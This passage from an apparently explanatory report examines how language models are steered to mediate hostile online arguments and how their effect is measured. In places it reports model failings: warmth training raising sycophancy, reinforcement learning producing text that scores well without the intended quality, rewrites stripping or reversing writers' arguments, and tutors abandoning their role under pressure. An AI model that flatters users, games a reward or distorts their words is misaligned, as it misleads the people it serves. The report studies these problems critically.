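The table isn't a fair comparison of the therapies, because some prompts were developed more than others. Cho and colleagues thought the Socratic approach was promising, so they gave its prompt more instructions and revised it more times. The Nonviolent Communication prompt did little more than name the method, and it scored below the plain prompt on every question. When Sun and colleagues spelled out the same method as rules, it produced small gains. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but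 it suggests that spelling out what the model should do works better than just naming a method.

The prompted GPT-4 moderators did much better than the fine-tuned Cosmo-XL, but the table does not show that prompting beats fine-tuning. Cosmo-XL is a much smaller model than GPT-4, and it had not been trained to moderate and had only one line of instruction for doing so. In a sample thread about China's social credit system, it argued with the participant and remarked on the good values of "asian people". The participant said it sounded racist, and it replied that it wasn't. A second version, which was given social rules of thumb by another model, Canary, called the comment ignorant and mentioned Angela Merkel for no obvious reason.

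### What usually goes wrong

Prompts that look quite different can produce nearly identical bots. In the thread about China, GPT-4 with the plain prompt thanked everyone for contributing and asked them to stay civil, keep to the topic and avoid personal attacks. With the Nonviolent Communication prompt, it thanked everyone for sharing their thoughts and asked them to be respectful, focus on ideas and avoid personal attacks. Neither reply mentioned a feeling or a need. Foote and colleagues tested their Reddit bots without knowing which prompt each one had. They found that this similarity was the most common failure, and reworded the prompts to make each strategy more explicit. Blind testing is worth copying because if the designers can't tell two bots apart, an experiment comparing them will find no difference, and someone may conclude that strategy doesn't matter.

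Both replies were also lectures. When the participant who received the second one answered that Americans are always condescending, the bot advised against generalisations. This advice is correct, but it's hard to imagine it calming anyone. *Scalable Conversational Moderation*, an earlier version of the study by Cho and colleagues, reported that the models often repeated "boilerplate guidelines". The longer Socratic prompt was meant to fix this, and partly did. Given this prompt in the same thread, the bot addressed the two participants separately and advised one of them to give specific examples of how the system infringes human rights. The prompt had asked for Socratic counterarguments, and the abridged sample contains counterarguments but no question, which is odd for a Socratic method.

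Language models' sympathetic replies also tend to follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared replies by people and by language models to Reddit users who had asked for emotional support. They sorted the contents into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing or offering advice, and looked for recurring sequences. A single template matched 83–90% of the models' replies. In this template, the reply restates what the person said and tells them their feelings make sense, perhaps with some encouragement, then gives advice and information, and often repeats the cycle. Human replies were more varied.

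Readers in the first of the two studies liked the formula, rating the models' replies at about 4.2 for empathy and the human replies at about 3.7. But these were replies to people who had asked for support. Someone who has just been rebuked for insulting a stranger may react differently to the same paragraph, particularly if the bot has already posted versions of it in other threads on the forum. Li and colleagues tested models as mediators in real flame wars and found them strong on neutrality but weaker on readability and human-like engagement.

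It is unclear whether prompting a model to apologise more would reduce hostility. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,000 English conversations with chatbots and found that, in 20 of 23 models, users were more likely to be hostile in the turn after an apology. However, models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. An apology usually follows a mistake, so users may be angry about the mistake rather than the apology. The hostility after apologies hardly justifies banning them, but it is a reason to test them before adding them to a prompt.

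Giving advice too early may be the hardest fault to correct, because models do it by default. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, between 89% and 99% of each model's replies contained advice, and no more than 11% contained a question. A rule about asking first has to overcome this tendency, and it fails to do so in the transcripts that Sun and colleagues print, in which a manager is furious with an employee who missed a deadline. With the rules in place, the model's first reply asks what the problem was, but its second tells the manager to take a deep breath and lists steps to take. With the standard prompt, the model follows the same pattern, recognising the manager's frustration and asking what happened before turning to advice in its second reply.

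Sun and colleagues give these two conversations very different scores, -1 for the standard prompt and +2 for the rules. They write that the standard prompt led the manager to threaten "consequences", but the abridged transcript for that prompt contains no threat. Instead, the steered conversation ends with the manager asking how to make the employee understand the consequences. The example therefore only weakly supports the rules, regardless of the average scores.

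A stricter instruction might help, such as "Your first two replies must each contain one question and no suggestions." A designer could check compliance automatically. But the instruction would bring back some of the rigidity that process-level rules are meant to avoid. If Ana arrived with a full account and a simple request, she would have to answer two pointless questions before getting any help.

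### How long the manner lasts

A model that posts one comment in a public thread has little chance to drift from its instructions, but a private chatbot, or one that mediates a thread for an afternoon, may have to follow them for dozens of turns.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned seven models fictional characters, among them a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, and tested them in conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the conversations went on, the models kept to their characters less well on all the measures of dialogue: what the characters knew, how they spoke and whether they stayed in role. The models' behaviour moved back towards what it would have been with no character. This effect was stronger when users brought practical tasks, such as planning a trip, than when they asked the character about itself. It occurred even though the conversations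 fitted easily within the amount of text the models could process, so the instructions were still available to them.

Commercial chatbots are polite by default, so a mediator that loses its instructions probably won't start insulting people. It is more likely to go back to acting like an ordinary assistant, with a sympathetic opening and a list of tips. It would lose its strategy of asking questions, not guessing at people's motives, and paying attention to both sides. Someone who checked only the bot's toxicity score would not notice the change.

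Models follow plain rules for longer than they stay in character, but their adherence to rules declines too. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested how well models keep to standing instructions over 50 turns. Even with a single instruction, given at the start, performance declined steadily, though by no more than 12%, and was still fairly good at the end. It declined faster when instructions were added during the conversation than when the model had them all from the start. A designer who thinks of a new rule partway through a conversation should therefore probably put it in the system prompt for the next one instead of adding it to the current one.

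The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured models' internal activity during conversations of up to 15 turns, without a system prompt. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when discussing coding and writing. They moved furthest from it in philosophical conversations about AI and in therapy-like ones, where a user was working through an emotional problem. Someone like Ana, who is frightened of losing her business, would be having a therapy-like conversation. So the default character that a steered model falls back on may be less steady with upset people than with programmers.

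Users also pressure models to abandon their assigned role. Students, for example, would often rather have the answer than a Socratic tutor's questions. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how tutors under sustained pressure gradually stop asking questions and give the answers instead. Even a model they had trained specifically to resist gave way within 16 turns in 32% of conversations with a simulated student who was trying to make it give in. An angry commenter usually wants a mediator to agree that the other person is a fool, but can be just as persistent as a student who wants the answer.

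The response to outright abuse depends heavily on which model the designer chooses. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models a harmless task and no system prompt, then sent five messages that grew from a neutral request to sustained abuse. No model ended the conversation in the first three turns. By the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the conversation over in 24 of its 48 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four models never did. Of those four, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available but did some of the task in only 7 runs, whereas xAI's Grok 4.5 did some of it in 44. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 runs and Gemini in none.

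A prompt for hostile discussions should therefore specify whether the model keeps going, sets a limit or leaves when a user becomes hostile toward it. Otherwise the designer gets whatever behavior the model's developer preferred, which may change with the next update. A prompt refined on one model also needs testing again on another.

A hostile argument can make a model rude, at least if the prompt asks it to speak for one of the people arguing. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) fed ChatGPT five real disputes over parking, one turn at a time, and asked each time for the most plausible response from one of the people involved. As the disputes went on, ChatGPT increasingly answered rudeness with rudeness, although it was milder than the people had been and often used sarcasm. A plausible reply in a heated dispute is a rude one, so ChatGPT was partly doing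 what the researchers had asked. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the model, GPT-4o, was no longer available and that it had since made its systems more reliable in long conversations. The experiment shows why a mediator's instructions should make clear that the model is a third party, especially when most of its input consists of two people insulting each other. It is no evidence that a model with such instructions would start swearing at Ana and Ben.

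The obvious remedy for fading is to repeat the instructions. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing so in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, model judges rated how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

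Repeating the full description at intervals slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. Waiting until the judges detected drift worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. A specific correction helped most. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, identified what was missing and wrote a few sentences about it. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average score still dropped from 26.6 to 18.9.

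A patient mediator is much closer to a chatbot's default behavior than a distractible schoolchild is, so it may need less correction. But the short reminder had no significant effect on the milder version of the student, which suggests that "remember your role" may not help a model keep up a subtle manner either. A specific correction for Ana and Ben's mediator might read: "Your last three replies gave advice. Ben hasn't said what would make the street feel safe, so ask him." Writing it requires a second model that reads the conversation, which costs money and can make mistakes too.

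## Steering by fine-tuning

Reminding a model of its instructions every few turns helps only if someone can write good instructions. Fine-tuning lets a designer teach things that are hard to put into words. Many people could collect a thousand good answers to insults or recognise a bad one, even though few could explain what makes an answer good.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on example replies until its own replies resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no example replies, but the model may end up writing text that scores well without having the quality the score is meant to measure.

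Mistakes take longer to correct, though, because fixing a flaw in the examples or the reward requires retraining the model. Moving to a newer model also requires repeating the training. Training for one quality can damage others, such as accuracy. The new manner can still wear off, as it sometimes did with the Socratic tutors that Shao and colleagues trained to resist pressure.

### Rewarding a politer rewrite

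In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite "inappropriate" arguments from online debates. This category includes abusive arguments, but also unintelligible or off-topic ones.

The researchers had no collection of rude arguments paired with polite versions, so they could not train on examples. They took a small version of the language model LLaMA, prompted it to make arguments more appropriate with minimal changes, and scored the results with two existing programs. One program estimates how appropriate the rewrite is, and the other estimates how close its meaning is to the original. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average:

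reward = w × appropriateness + (1 − w) × similarity

The designer chooses w, the weight on appropriateness. The researchers also subtract a small penalty that grows as the model's wording diverges from what the untrained model would have written. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well.

Suppose the model is rewriting Ana's message, "The bike crowd won't be happy until every shop on this street is boarded up. Selfish idiots." The table shows three possible rewrites, with invented scores and the reward each would earn at four weights, ignoring the penalty.

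| Rewrite | Appropriateness | Similarity | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bike crowd won't be happy until every shop on this street is boarded up." | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "I'm afraid the cycle lane will put shops on this street out of business." | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| "Cycling and local shops both matter, and we should listen to every view." | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

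At w = 0.4, the first rewrite scores highest by a small margin, so training would encourage the model to delete "selfish idiots" but keep the accusation against cyclists. At 0.5 and 0.6, the second scores highest, and it keeps Ana's argument in calmer words. Above about w = 0.73, the third scores highest, and it removes her argument.

Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a version of the model at each of these four weights. On 225 arguments, they compared the four versions' rewrites with those of the prompted model before training and those of people they had hired. Five native English speakers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5. Annotators also compared rewrites in pairs for overall quality and appropriateness, which gave each version an average rank from 1 (best) to 6.

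| Version | Rewrites a classifier accepted as appropriate | Appropriateness, rated by people | Meaning kept, rated by people | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Trained, w = 0.4 | 37% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Trained, w = 0.5 | 83% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Trained, w = 0.6 | 93% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Trained, w = 1 | 96% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human rewriters | 77% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

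The annotators preferred the version that kept the least meaning, ranking it first for 45% of the arguments, compared with 20% for the human rewrites. But the ranking task explicitly mentioned appropriateness, and the annotators were judging as readers. The people who wrote the arguments might have chosen differently. When the researchers combined the ratings for appropriateness, meaning and fluency, the human rewrites came first and the prompted model second, ahead of all four trained versions. Training each version took about two days on four high-end graphics processors.

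One of the paper's examples shows what readers were giving up. A commenter wanted "some dumb Texan" tried for war crimes along with Tony Blair. The model trained at w = 0.4 corrected a typo but kept the insult. The other three trained models removed both the insult and the demand for a trial, and the one trained only for appropriateness added a line about international cooperation.

Annotators also noticed that some rewrites reversed the writer's position, occasionally by changing a single word. An assistant that did this to Ana's comment would have her arguing for the cycle lane. She could catch the mistake if the assistant showed her the rewrite before she posted it, but not if the platform rewrote her comment automatically. Ziegenbein and colleagues say their system isn't ready for real use.

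### Calm answers to disagreeable users

If no suitable examples exist, another model can write them. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) did this to address a side effect of training models to be warm. They cite earlier research in which such training made models less accurate and increased sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) by 11 percentage points. A sycophantic mediator might well agree with Ana that cyclists are selfish, which would be worse than having no mediator.

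Cheung and Yang suspected that warm models are also easier to talk into harmful answers. They argue that the assistant in ordinary friendly chats is both warm and compliant, so a model trained on those chats learns the two habits together. With a difficult user, the assistant has to stay friendly without giving in. To choose the kind of difficult user, they trained a model on each of ten sets of dialogues, with one set for users at each end of five standard personality traits. Training on dialogues with disagreeable users made the model most resistant to harmful requests.

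For the main comparison, GPT-4o rewrote exchanges from real chatbot conversations in two steps. First it made the user's message blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, without changing the request. Then it wrote a warm, calm answer to the new message that kept the content of the original answer. It was instructed to acknowledge tension without mirroring hostility, refuse harmful requests and avoid sycophantic agreement with manipulative users.

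In an invented example, "How does the council choose where to put cycle lanes?" might become "How does the council really choose where cycle lanes go? Spare me the PR version." The new answer might begin, "Fair enough, official explanations can be hard to trust," and then explain the process. This procedure produced 3,069 pairs.

Cheung and Yang trained four small models on these pairs and tested them with 300 harmful requests. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse. It also gives results for generic warmth training, which rewrites only the assistant's answers, and for training that rewrites only the user's messages.

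| Model | No extra training | Generic warmth | Disagreeable users, original answers | Disagreeable users, calm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 38% | 52% | 18% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 96% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 40% | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral (7B) | 61% | 36% | 32% | 27% |

The paired rewrites did better than generic warmth on all four models, although only Llama's difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Llama had the most room for improvement because it started with little safety training. SmolLM3 and Qwen refused slightly less often than before fine-tuning. On a second test with trickier requests, the paired rewrites again did better than generic warmth on three models but worse on Qwen.

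Rewriting only the user's messages produced the most refusals on three of the four models, but it didn't reliably make the models warmer. Adding the calm answers made all four warmer than they were at the start, but lowered their scores on a test of general knowledge by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so the counts don't measure the quality of the refusals. When asked how to torture someone, one model trained on the paired rewrites apologised, said it wasn't sure what the user meant and offered to help if the user explained. In another printed conversation, a model avoided giving the harmful answer but conversed poorly, beginning its answers to five successive questions about a hacking tool by calling the tool a "trusty sidekick".

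None of this work tested whether an angry person calms down. The harmful requests were not insults, and the disagreeable users in the training data were blunt rather than abusive. The method could still help a private chatbot stay friendly with hostile users without agreeing with them, but a designer would need to train it on ruder examples and test it with angry people.

### Training for what happens next

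A reward for appropriateness is based on the model's own text, but Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, rewarded replies for the conversation they were likely to produce. The replies are counterspeech, which answers hate speech with an objection, facts or a friendlier view instead of removing it.

To learn what follows such replies, the researchers collected conversations from 39 subreddits where abuse was likely. They measured two outcomes. One was whether the person who had posted the hateful comment came back and, if so, whether the new comment was also hateful. The best result was a return without hate. The other outcome was the incivility of the whole conversation after the reply, which they calculated as:

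S = 0.8U − 0.2C

U is the sum of the square roots of each person's number of uncivil comments, and C is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square roots, one person who posts four rude comments adds 2 to U, while four people who post one each add 4, so a pile-on counts as worse than one person ranting. Under the formula's weights, a discussion with four civil comments and one rude one, each from a different person, scores 0, the same as silence. A lively argument can therefore score low even when most of its comments are civil.

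The researchers then trained classifiers to predict these outcomes from only the hateful comment and the reply. During reinforcement learning, a reply earned 2 points if the classifier predicted low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high. In a separate version, it earned 2 points if the classifier predicted that the hateful commenter would return without hate, 1 if they would not return and 0 if they would return with more hate. As in the work on rewriting, a penalty kept the model close to its original wording.

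Hong and colleagues compared this training with simpler methods, all applied to the small model Llama 2. The percentages below are the classifiers' predictions, with replies by paid crowdworkers included for comparison.

| Method | Low incivility | Return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for counterspeech | 23% | 18% |
| Prompt also asking for low incivility afterwards | 54% | 49% |
| The same prompt, choosing the best of ten replies | 86% | 55% |
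| Fine-tuning on real replies that led to low incivility | 18% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning for low incivility | 77% | 71% |
| Crowdworkers' replies | 27% | 37% |

Reinforcement learning did well, but so did generating ten replies and keeping the one a classifier rated best, which needs no training of the language model. The evaluation favored both methods because it used the same classifier that had rewarded or picked the replies. When that classifier predicted low incivility in real conversations, it was right only about a third of the time, and a model trained on its scores would inherit its mistakes.

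Two graduate assistants who rated 50 replies from each of three methods came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They thought 54% of the best-of-ten replies were likely to be effective, compared with 72% for reinforcement learning and 80% for a model fine-tuned on counterspeech that experts had helped write. The classifier had predicted low incivility for only 23% of that fine-tuned model's replies. Many of the prompted replies were in the wrong format for Reddit, such as essays or letters, which probably hurt their ratings.

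The raters may not have been good judges either. They approved of a reply from the fine-tuned model that told someone they were "living in a fantasy world", which could easily start another argument. They also approved of a reply from the reinforcement-learning model that began, "It is important to treat everyone with respect and dignity." People tend to find that sort of lecture condescending.

Hong and colleagues considered it difficult and arguably unethical to post the replies on social media, so nobody who had written a hateful comment ever responded to one of the replies, and the 71% figure is a forecast of people's behaviour. Such forecasts can be accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a program that predicts whether users will give a chatbot's reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the program's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes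 in how often real users gave that reaction. But whether an argument turns civil is probably harder to predict, because a Love reaction takes one click straight after the reply, while the course of an argument also depends on who else joins in.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had the intended readers judge the texts, rather than programs as in the designs so far. They built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to write statements that people with different views could all endorse. It consists of two fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. One writes statements, and the other predicts how each group member would rank them. The researchers trained both on data from successive rounds of human participants.

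The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question, usually with five people:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first copy writes many candidate statements. The second predicts each person's ranking of them, and a simulated election picks the ones to show.
3. The participants rank these statements, and the winner goes back to the group.
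4. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
5. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator. These mediators received some training and were promised a generous bonus for writing statements their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, so this result doesn't show that the machine can outperform professionals.

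The criticisms improved the statements. In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. Revision also raised the weight given to minority opinions from 0.29, which matched the minority's share of the group, to 0.36.

People's positions on the issues also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this as the gap between the percentages agreeing and disagreeing with a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after groups used the machine, but did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Positions converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the machine.

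This is a reduction in ideological polarisation, and it provides little evidence about hostility. Participants never spoke to each other directly, so they could not trade insults. The researchers had also vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. They say the machine cannot moderate a discussion and may produce a harmful statement if people's opinions are harmful.

A shared statement also serves a different purpose from a reply in a quarrel. For Ana and Ben, the Habermas Machine might write, "We want a street where shops can survive and nobody gets hit by a van." Both could honestly endorse that, but it doesn't address the insults they have traded in front of their neighbours. A reply has to address those insults, and it has to reach people who are already angry and haven't agreed to spend 15 minutes on an exercise. If the reply doesn't suit Ana's mood, she can answer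 with another insult, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants can only criticise the draft in private.

Tessler and colleagues' training method could still be useful, because a mediator could learn to predict Ana's and Ben's reactions separately instead of relying on one score for how polite its reply sounds. That would require feedback from many people who have received such replies in real arguments.

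### Changing the model's internal activity

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without written instructions or further training. It alters the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. A researcher can record activations for texts with and without some quality, such as calm and angry versions of the same message, and take the average difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model generates text should make the text calmer. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning, and designers can combine it with prompts.

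Nobody appears to have tested this method on a heated debate. The closest experiment may be in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where a steered assistant held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who was emotionally overwhelmed but not arguing with anyone. *ConVAWG* (2026) instead uses the technique to set the level of toxicity in artificial examples of abuse. Side effects are also a concern, since a mediator that became calmer but vaguer would not be much help in a dispute. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Steering Shifts Discourse* that steering also changed how formal and ambiguous the text was and how it used evidence, though a second adjustment reversed about 78% of these changes.

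### When to train and when to prompt

Neither fine-tuning nor prompting always works better. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no method of generating counterspeech is best in every setting, and that large prompted models have outperformed smaller fine-tuned ones in some. The prompted moderators that Cho and colleagues tested also did better than a fine-tuned dialogue model. But Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model. Chinchilla had the advantage of being trained on the preferences of people doing exactly that task.

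For most designers, a detailed prompt on a strong current model is the sensible place to start. The prompt's wording can matter a lot. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, asking for replies that would lead to civil conversation more than doubled the share that the classifier rated favourably. If the replies are uneven, the system can write several and pick one, but it needs a good way to choose.

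Training makes more sense when the designer has plenty of feedback from people in the situation the model will face, or when the model keeps slipping out of the intended manner despite reminders. It may also suit a platform that wants to run a small model on its own computers, perhaps to avoid sending users' private messages to another company. Having a classifier that scores politeness is a poor reason to train, because a model can easily score well by removing what the person wanted to say. The designer should test the trained model on more than its tone, including whether it still refuses harmful requests, gets facts right and leaves people's arguments intact.

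## Measuring hostility and testing on simulated users

Once a model replies as its designer intended, researchers need to test whether it reduces hostility. They mostly use toxicity classifiers, model judges, surveys, and records of what people do. The table shows what each can reveal about the model's reply, the person's next message, and their later behaviour.

| Instrument | Model's reply | Person's next message | Later behaviour |
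|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Yes | Yes | Only if someone collects the later posts |
| Model judge | Yes | Yes | Only if someone collects the later posts |
| Survey | What people thought of it | What people felt, or say they felt | Only what people report about themselves |
| Behavioural record | No | Whether they answered, left or had a comment removed | Yes |

### Four instruments

A toxicity classifier is a program trained on comments that people have labelled. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. It gives each comment a toxicity score, and researchers often count comments above a cut-off as toxic. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) used a cut-off of 0.6 and found that about 5% of replies by 1,186 politically active X users exceeded it.

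Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Anyone whose trial runs past that date should rescore all of its text with the replacement tool, including posts from before the bot arrived. Otherwise, the switch could look like a change in behaviour.

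A model judge can assess things that a classifier wasn't built to measure, such as whether a mediator took sides, but its ratings can be too high. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people talk to a customer-service model and rate the conversation, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the customer-service model seemed by 55% of the rating scale. This is a serious error when testing mediators, because people often dislike them for sounding like machines.

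Model judges also miss cases they are meant to find. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used one to find messages in which users disputed what a chatbot had told them. On a public collection of such disagreements, the judge caught only about 45%.

Surveys are the most direct way to measure affective polarisation, because it is a feeling of dislike that people can hide in what they write. They are less useful for finding out what a conversation achieved, since a user might rate a mediator highly and still insult someone else the next day. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* cites earlier research in which users' satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they reasoned or performed afterwards.

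A behavioural record would show that second insult. It is the only one of the four that can reveal a lasting change without relying on people's own accounts, which is why the researchers who tested bots on Reddit tracked later posts. But the posts still have to be sorted into insults and non-insults. When there are thousands, a classifier or a language model usually does this, and its mistakes end up in the record. A drop in insults can also mean that people posted less or left.

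### When "you" counts as toxic

With Perspective closing, many researchers will turn to language models to label comments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers, who saw each comment on its own, had labelled 7.6% of them toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% toxic, and its false alarms were much more common when a comment addressed someone. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

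The table shows how often each labeller flagged comments that the crowd had called non-toxic. Second-person words are "you", "your" and similar forms. Detoxify is a conventional classifier that stood in for Perspective.

| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| A single crowd worker | 6% | 10% |

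This bias can change what researchers conclude about escalation. People say "you" more as an exchange goes on. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of thread openers contained a second-person word, but 61% of comments six or more replies down did. A labeller that reacts to "you" will therefore tend to find more toxicity deeper in a thread, even if there isn't any more. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to third-person words throughout a sample, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared.

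Arguments can still escalate. By the crowd's labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.4 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one, which fits the idea that people respond to insults with insults. But a researcher with a biased labeller may find a general rise in toxicity that isn't there, and then credit a mediator with stopping it.

Three obvious remedies made the distortion larger: telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, letting it reason at length before answering, and showing it the comment that each reply answered. Checking how well a labeller agrees with people doesn't expose the problem. In one comparison, Haiku's labels matched the crowd's more closely than those of Google's Gemma 3 did, yet Haiku's showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling. The bias was mostly absent when Haiku labelled conversations between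 people and chatbots, so it may matter less for a private chatbot than for a public thread.

These results suggest that a mediator could lower a thread's measured toxicity without making anyone less hostile, though nobody seems to have tested this. If a mediator persuaded everyone in Ana and Ben's group to stop saying "you", Ben's "cry about your parking, you heartless moron" might become "let her cry about her parking, the heartless moron", which is no less insulting.

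Suppose 100 comments in the group contain "you" and 20 of them are hostile. These counts are invented, but the flag rates come from an experiment in which Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in toxic comments and in clearly non-toxic replies.

| Comments | Number | Haiku flags, with "you" | Haiku flags, without "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20 | 14.8 (74.0%) | 13.0 (65.1%) |
| Not hostile | 80 | 22.7 (28.4%) | 15.6 (19.5%) |
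| Total | 100 | 37.5 | 28.6 |

Measured toxicity falls by nearly a quarter, but all 20 hostile comments remain. Most of the drop comes from comments that were already harmless.

The same bias could distort a comparison between strategies. Nonviolent Communication encourages people to talk about their own feelings and needs, so they would probably say "I" more and "you" less. A model labeller might then rank it above a strategy that gets people to question each other, even if both worked equally well.

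### Scores for 737 flame wars

Li and colleagues tested language models as mediators, using a model judge and simulated users. They collected 1,834 posts from Reddit forums on subjects such as gaming, parenting and religion, and had Gemini 2.5 score how likely each was to have a flame war in its comments. After filtering, they had 737 threads, each centred on the two users who quarrelled most.

Twelve models judged what had gone wrong in each thread and wrote a reply to calm it. For each thread, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 proposed principles that a good mediator should follow. GPT-4.1 merged their lists, and three trained annotators reviewed the results. A model judge then used the principles to score each model's work out of 10.

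Average scores ranged only from 7.81, for Llama-3.2-3B, to 8.41, for two Claude 4.5 models. Commercial models scored higher on average than open ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that they clearly outperform them. But GPT-5 scored 8.21, slightly below the small open model Qwen3-8B at 8.23, and a model with just 1.7 billion parameters scored 8.03.

When every model scores about 8, either they are all good mediators or the judge can't distinguish them well. The judge was LLaMA-3-8B, a small model grading much more capable ones. The published scores don't include a human mediator or a deliberately poor reply, such as "Calm down, both of you," so it's hard to know how good an 8 is. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models also helped write the principles they were then scored on, which may have given them an advantage.

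For the simulation, Li and colleagues inserted a mediator's message into a thread and had another model write the users' next replies. They report results for the six open models as mediators. Argumentativeness, a measure of disagreement relative to politeness, barely differed between them, ranging from 5.99 to 6.42. Their toxicity score, which is the rate of words from a negative word list rather than a classifier's score, ranged from 25.42 to 39.92.

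They write that mediation reduced toxicity and the use of exclamation marks. But their results table has no baseline, such as the original threads or simulated threads without a mediator. The figures can therefore show that users' replies were milder after one mediator than after another, but not that any mediator helped.

Adding the original threads wouldn't fully solve this. People wrote the originals and a model wrote the continuations, so a difference between them might only show that the model writes more politely than Reddit users. A fair baseline would have the same simulator continue the same thread without a mediator.

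It's also unclear which model played the users. The description of the method lists Qwen3-4B, while the description of the experiments lists LLaMA-3-8B. This matters because Qwen3-4B was also the mediator followed by the fewest negative words. If it played the users as well, the mediator that appeared to do best was tested on users played by the same model.

Li and colleagues also compared the models' messages with messages written by human mediators. The models' messages were about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations longer and denser, and about 2 standard deviations less readable. The human mediators asked more questions and said "you" more often. Their messages came from an earlier dataset, so some of the differences may arise because the quarrels were different. Still, a long, formal comment is a poor fit for a thread of one-line insults. A labeller like Haiku might also rate human mediators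 as more toxic just because they address people directly.

### What simulated users get wrong

Some tests of mediators use only simulated users. In the benchmark *SoCRATES* (2026), language models play all the disputants, and people only check the scoring and whether the models stay in character.

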